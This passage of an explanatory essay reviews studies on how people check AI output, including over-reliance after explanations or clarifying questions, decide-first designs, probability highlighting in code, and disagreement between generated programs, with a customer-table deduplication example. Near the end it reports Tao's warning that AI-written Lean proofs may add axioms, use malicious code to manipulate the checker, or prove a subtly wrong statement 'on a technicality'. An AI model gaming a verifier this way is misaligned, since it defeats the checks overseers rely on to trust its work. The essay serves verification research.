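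A longer explanation from the model may make a misreading harder to notice. In the experiment with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants were more confident in their answers and less likely to ask follow-up questions when the model's response included an explanation, sources or both. A paragraph on why e-mail addresses identify customers well could therefore reassure the owner when a bare statement would have made him think.

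Questions can reassure people too. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday choices such as buying a smart lock or finding a flat in Chicago. Half answered two questions about their preferences before seeing the model's recommendation. Each participant got one recommendation that met all the written requirements and two that each broke one. In the lock example, one question was whether the participant wanted to install the lock personally. The faulty recommendation matched the answer but allowed two weeks for delivery, although the requirements called for installation within one week.

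| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty recommendations where the participant named the error | 38% | 30% |

The last difference was not statistically significant. Part of the rise in acceptance also has an explanation other than less checking. Without questions, the recommendation followed preferences the researchers had picked at random, so people had more reasons to ask for changes unrelated to the error. The shorter reading time is clearer evidence that people who had answered questions checked less.

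If the acceptance rates for faulty recommendations carried over to ordinary use, asking questions would have to prevent more than a quarter of wrong results to reduce the number accepted, since 39% is three quarters of 52%. Good questions about an ambiguous request could easily do that. Zheng and colleagues planted their errors regardless of the answers, so their experiment measured how much asking questions increased acceptance of errors but could not measure how many errors it would prevent.

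People were less likely to catch errors in the topics they had just discussed. When the error lay in a part that a question had covered, they accepted 60% of the recommendations and named the error in 23% of cases. When it lay elsewhere, they accepted 43% and named the error in 37%. The comparison is slightly biased towards acceptance on the covered topics, because there the recommendation always matched the participant's preference. Even so, the shop owner is likely to have the same problem. Suppose the model asks whether to keep the oldest or the newest row, and he answers "the newest". The new table has Ana's current address, as he asked, but Mia is still missing. He has just settled how to treat duplicates, so he may see little reason to check which rows the model counted as the same person.

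### Deciding before seeing the answer

Reviewers tend to adopt the interpretation of the task that they find in the work. One way to prevent this is to have the reviewer write down the expected result before looking at the work. For the five-row table, the colleague might write "Ana at her new address, Ben, Mia". If she then opened a table with two rows, she would know something was wrong without studying the code.

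Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think*, before language models were in wide use. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one that had few. A simulated AI offered suggestions and was right about the ingredient to remove three times in four. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in the picture, so it explained in detail how to replace something else. The explanation made sense for the ingredients the AI had recognised.

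Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think. Depending on the design, they chose before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Designs that force thinking |
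|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, without lowering overall results. But people using them still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not evidence that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

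Participants liked and trusted the AI less in the conditions where they resisted its mistakes better, which suggests that they would switch such a design off if they could. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than others. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, that group's accuracy when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. For everyone else, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant.

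In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted plausible misinformation in a model's answers and measured how much of it ended up in people's work on a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the logs of 77 participants showed that those who relied least on the model had read the task carefully, while those who relied most skipped that step and often copied whole paragraphs. This doesn't prove that reading the task first protects anyone, because careful people may simply be more likely both to read the task and to check the answers. But writing down an expected result first at least makes it hard to skip reading the task.

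*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* describes the opposite risk, that people who decide first can anchor on their own answer instead of the model's. Clinicians listed possible diagnoses before consulting AMIE, a language model for medical diagnosis, and tended to anchor on their own lists. The researchers suspect that the two-stage procedure made this worse. The anchoring may partly explain why clinicians using AMIE did less well than AMIE alone.

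In the invented example of 100 shop owners, suppose the model and the colleague each choose a reading independently, in proportion to how many owners want it. On average, the model then produces 58.5 wrong tables, and the colleague's written expectation conflicts with about 37 of them. It also conflicts with about 22 of the 41.5 correct tables. She would make those 22 tables wrong if she insisted on her own reading, but if she asked the owner about each conflict, she would find nearly two thirds of the misreadings.

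An owner who checks his own table doesn't have this problem, because the correct result is the one he expects. He still has to think of Mia when he writes down what he expects, which is easy with five rows and hard with 50,000.

### Highlighting doubtful code

A tool could use a model's own token probabilities to highlight code for a reviewer to check, much as a spell-checker underlines words. These probabilities separate right programs from wrong ones poorly, but highlights might still help a person who knows the task. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each programmer had ten minutes per program to correct three short programs by Codex, all containing errors. One program had no highlights, one highlighted the tokens Codex had given a low probability, and one highlighted the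 tokens programmers were most likely to edit.

To find those last tokens, the researchers had asked nine other programmers to correct the same programs and recorded what they changed.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

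Highlighting low-probability tokens did not help on any measure. Highlighting the tokens that programmers were likely to edit made them faster than highlighting low-probability tokens did, and they typed less than they did with no highlights. The differences in tests passed were not significant.

Codex often gave low probabilities to the start of a test or loop, or to the name of a new variable, because there are many correct ways to write them. One program converted numbers to base 7 and wrongly added a "0" to every result. The highlights based on probability marked harmless words such as `if` and `return` but missed the "0", which was the only thing the other kind of highlighting marked. One participant reported ignoring the low-probability highlights because there were so many.

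Low-probability highlighting might work better for the customer table than this suggests. If the model gives `subset` a probability of 0.85 and then chooses `"email"` with 0.65 over `"name"` with 0.35, the e-mail reading has a total probability of about 0.55, as in the example of the 100 owners. Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted tokens below about 0.69, so `"email"` would be marked, but the colleague could not see the alternative from the highlight alone. In interviews after the tasks, the researchers also showed participants a design that listed alternative completions. A reviewer who saw `"name"` offered in place of `"email"` might ask what counts as a customer. But if nearly all similar code in the training data used the e-mail column, the token would have a high probability and no highlight.

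Highlighting likely edits is also limited, because it depends on corrections people have already made to the code. Nine programmers who had never heard of Mia would leave the line unchanged, so their corrections would give no reason to highlight it.

### When independent attempts disagree

Another signal needs no access to probabilities. The user can have the model do the same task several times and compare what the programs do. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define *incoherence* as the chance that two independently generated programs give different outputs on an input drawn at random. The error rate is the chance that one generated program gives a wrong output on such an input. They prove that

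incoherence ≤ 2 × error rate

If two programs that a model writes for the same task give different outputs on the same input, at least one of them must be wrong. Any disagreement therefore proves that the model sometimes gets the task wrong, and a model that is always right never produces a disagreement. Each program's chance of being wrong is the model's error rate, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most twice that rate.

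Valentin and colleagues tested the measure with 16 models on two sets of short Python exercises. Each model wrote ten programs per exercise, and the researchers ran them on about a thousand generated inputs. When some of the programs for an exercise were wrong, the programs disagreed 69% of the time on one set and 66% on the other, which is a good result for a check that needs no correct answer.

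Generating more programs exposed more errors but cost more. With GPT-4o, two programs revealed 33% to 40% of the faulty exercises, and 50 programs revealed about 82%. Detection also depended on how varied the output was. On the larger set, it rose from 54% to 81% when the researchers raised the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model choose less probable tokens more often.

Agreement among the programs was only weak evidence that they were correct. On the larger set of exercises, the average error rate was 30% overall and 19% where no programs disagreed. On the smaller set, the rates were about 11% and 5%.

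When a model misreads a request, the absence of any sign of trouble can be misleading. The table below shows the different results that the three readings give on the five-row customer table. The owner wants one row per person, and the model carries out each reading without error.

| Probability of the e-mail, person and exact-copy readings | Two results differ | Ten results show some difference | Wrong for this owner |
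|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 | 58.5% | 99.7% | 70% |
| 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 5.9% | 26% | 98% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

As the model chooses the e-mail reading more often, its programs disagree less, while the owner's chance of getting a wrong table rises. The inequality still holds in every row, because it guarantees only that disagreement implies error, and programs can agree and still be wrong. In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, comparing runs would also give no warning about the incomplete requests that had lost an age range, since every run of a given task made the same mistake. Comparing programs from different models helps only to the extent that those models don't share the misreading, and models often share mistakes.

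The guarantee also assumes that each task has one correct behaviour. If the owner doesn't care about row order, two correct tables with their rows in different orders would count as a disagreement and cause a false alarm.

The input on which the programs disagree may be more useful than the number. If one program keeps Mia and another drops her, the model can show the owner both tables and ask which he wants. He doesn't have to foresee the problem or understand pandas. In the first row of the table above, ten attempts would almost always produce such a question.

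### Examples and real data

The owner might also add an example to his request, saying that Ana appears twice and her new address should stay. That rules out the original faulty line, but `drop_duplicates(subset=["email"], keep="last")` fits the example and still drops Mia. Only an example with a shared address distinguishes the two readings, and an owner who thinks of one has already noticed the ambiguity.

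Tests that miss a case can mislead even people who know the task, as happened with the base 7 program. Deleting the extra "0" made the program pass every test the researchers supplied, but it failed in one unusual case that the tests didn't cover. Eight of the 30 programmers made that mistake. Among them, those who had the "0" highlighted submitted soonest, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 for those with no highlights. These groups are far too small to show whether the highlight made people careless.

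Running the code on real data can supply cases that nobody thought of, provided that someone looks at the right part of the result. The owner's attention goes naturally to the two rows that remain, but the evidence of the misreading is in the three rows that the code removed:

| Removed | Kept in its place | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Row 5, Ben | Row 3, Ben | Nothing |
| Row 2, Ana, new address | Row 1, Ana, old address | Address |
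| Row 4, Mia | Row 3, Ben | Name |

The model reported removing three duplicate customers, but only two of the three rows it removed were duplicates. In a list that shows each removed row beside the row that stayed, a colleague who has never heard of Mia can see that the code treated her as a copy of Ben. For a table of 50,000 rows, a short script could show only the removed rows whose name differs from the one in the row that stayed. It would also list customers whose names appear with two spellings, so the owner would have some false alarms to sort through.

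None of the experiments above tested such a list, and it has gaps. Someone must decide to compare names, which already requires some doubt about what counts as a customer. A small sample of the data may contain no shared address. Some misreadings concern facts that the data doesn't contain, such as whether the owner wants the table for posting parcels or sending a newsletter. For a newsletter, one row per e-mail address could be right.

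### Proofs of the wrong statement

The strictest check on a program is a *formal proof*, which a computer can verify step by step and which covers every possible input instead of a few examples. But it proves only that the program meets the formal statement. If the statement is that the new table never contains the same e-mail address twice, a program that deletes every row meets it. Adding that every address in the old table must also appear in the new one rules out that program, but the line that drops Mia still satisfies both conditions for every possible table, so a proof checker would rightly accept the proof.

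Terence Tao described the same gap in mathematics on Mastodon in February 2026. The organisers of the First Proof challenge were about to publish their solutions to its ten problems, and he expected many claims of AI-generated proofs, some of them dubious. Tao recommended Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. He wrote that Lean, used correctly, can give extremely high confidence that a proof establishes the desired claim, but that if an AI system wrote the Lean proof without expert supervision, the certificate could be unsatisfactory or even worthless.

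He named two kinds of failure. The proof may add axioms beyond Lean's standard three or use malicious code to manipulate the system. Or the formal version of the theorem may contain a subtle error that allows a proof "on a technicality". He considered this a particular risk when an AI system also wrote the formal version.

A program can list the axioms that a proof uses, so the first kind of failure is fairly easy to look for. Finding the second kind takes a person who knows what the theorem should say and can read its formal statement. This still saves a lot of reading when the proof runs to hundreds of pages and the statement to a few lines. For the customer table, the statement would be longer than the code, and the owner would still have to notice that it was about addresses rather than people.
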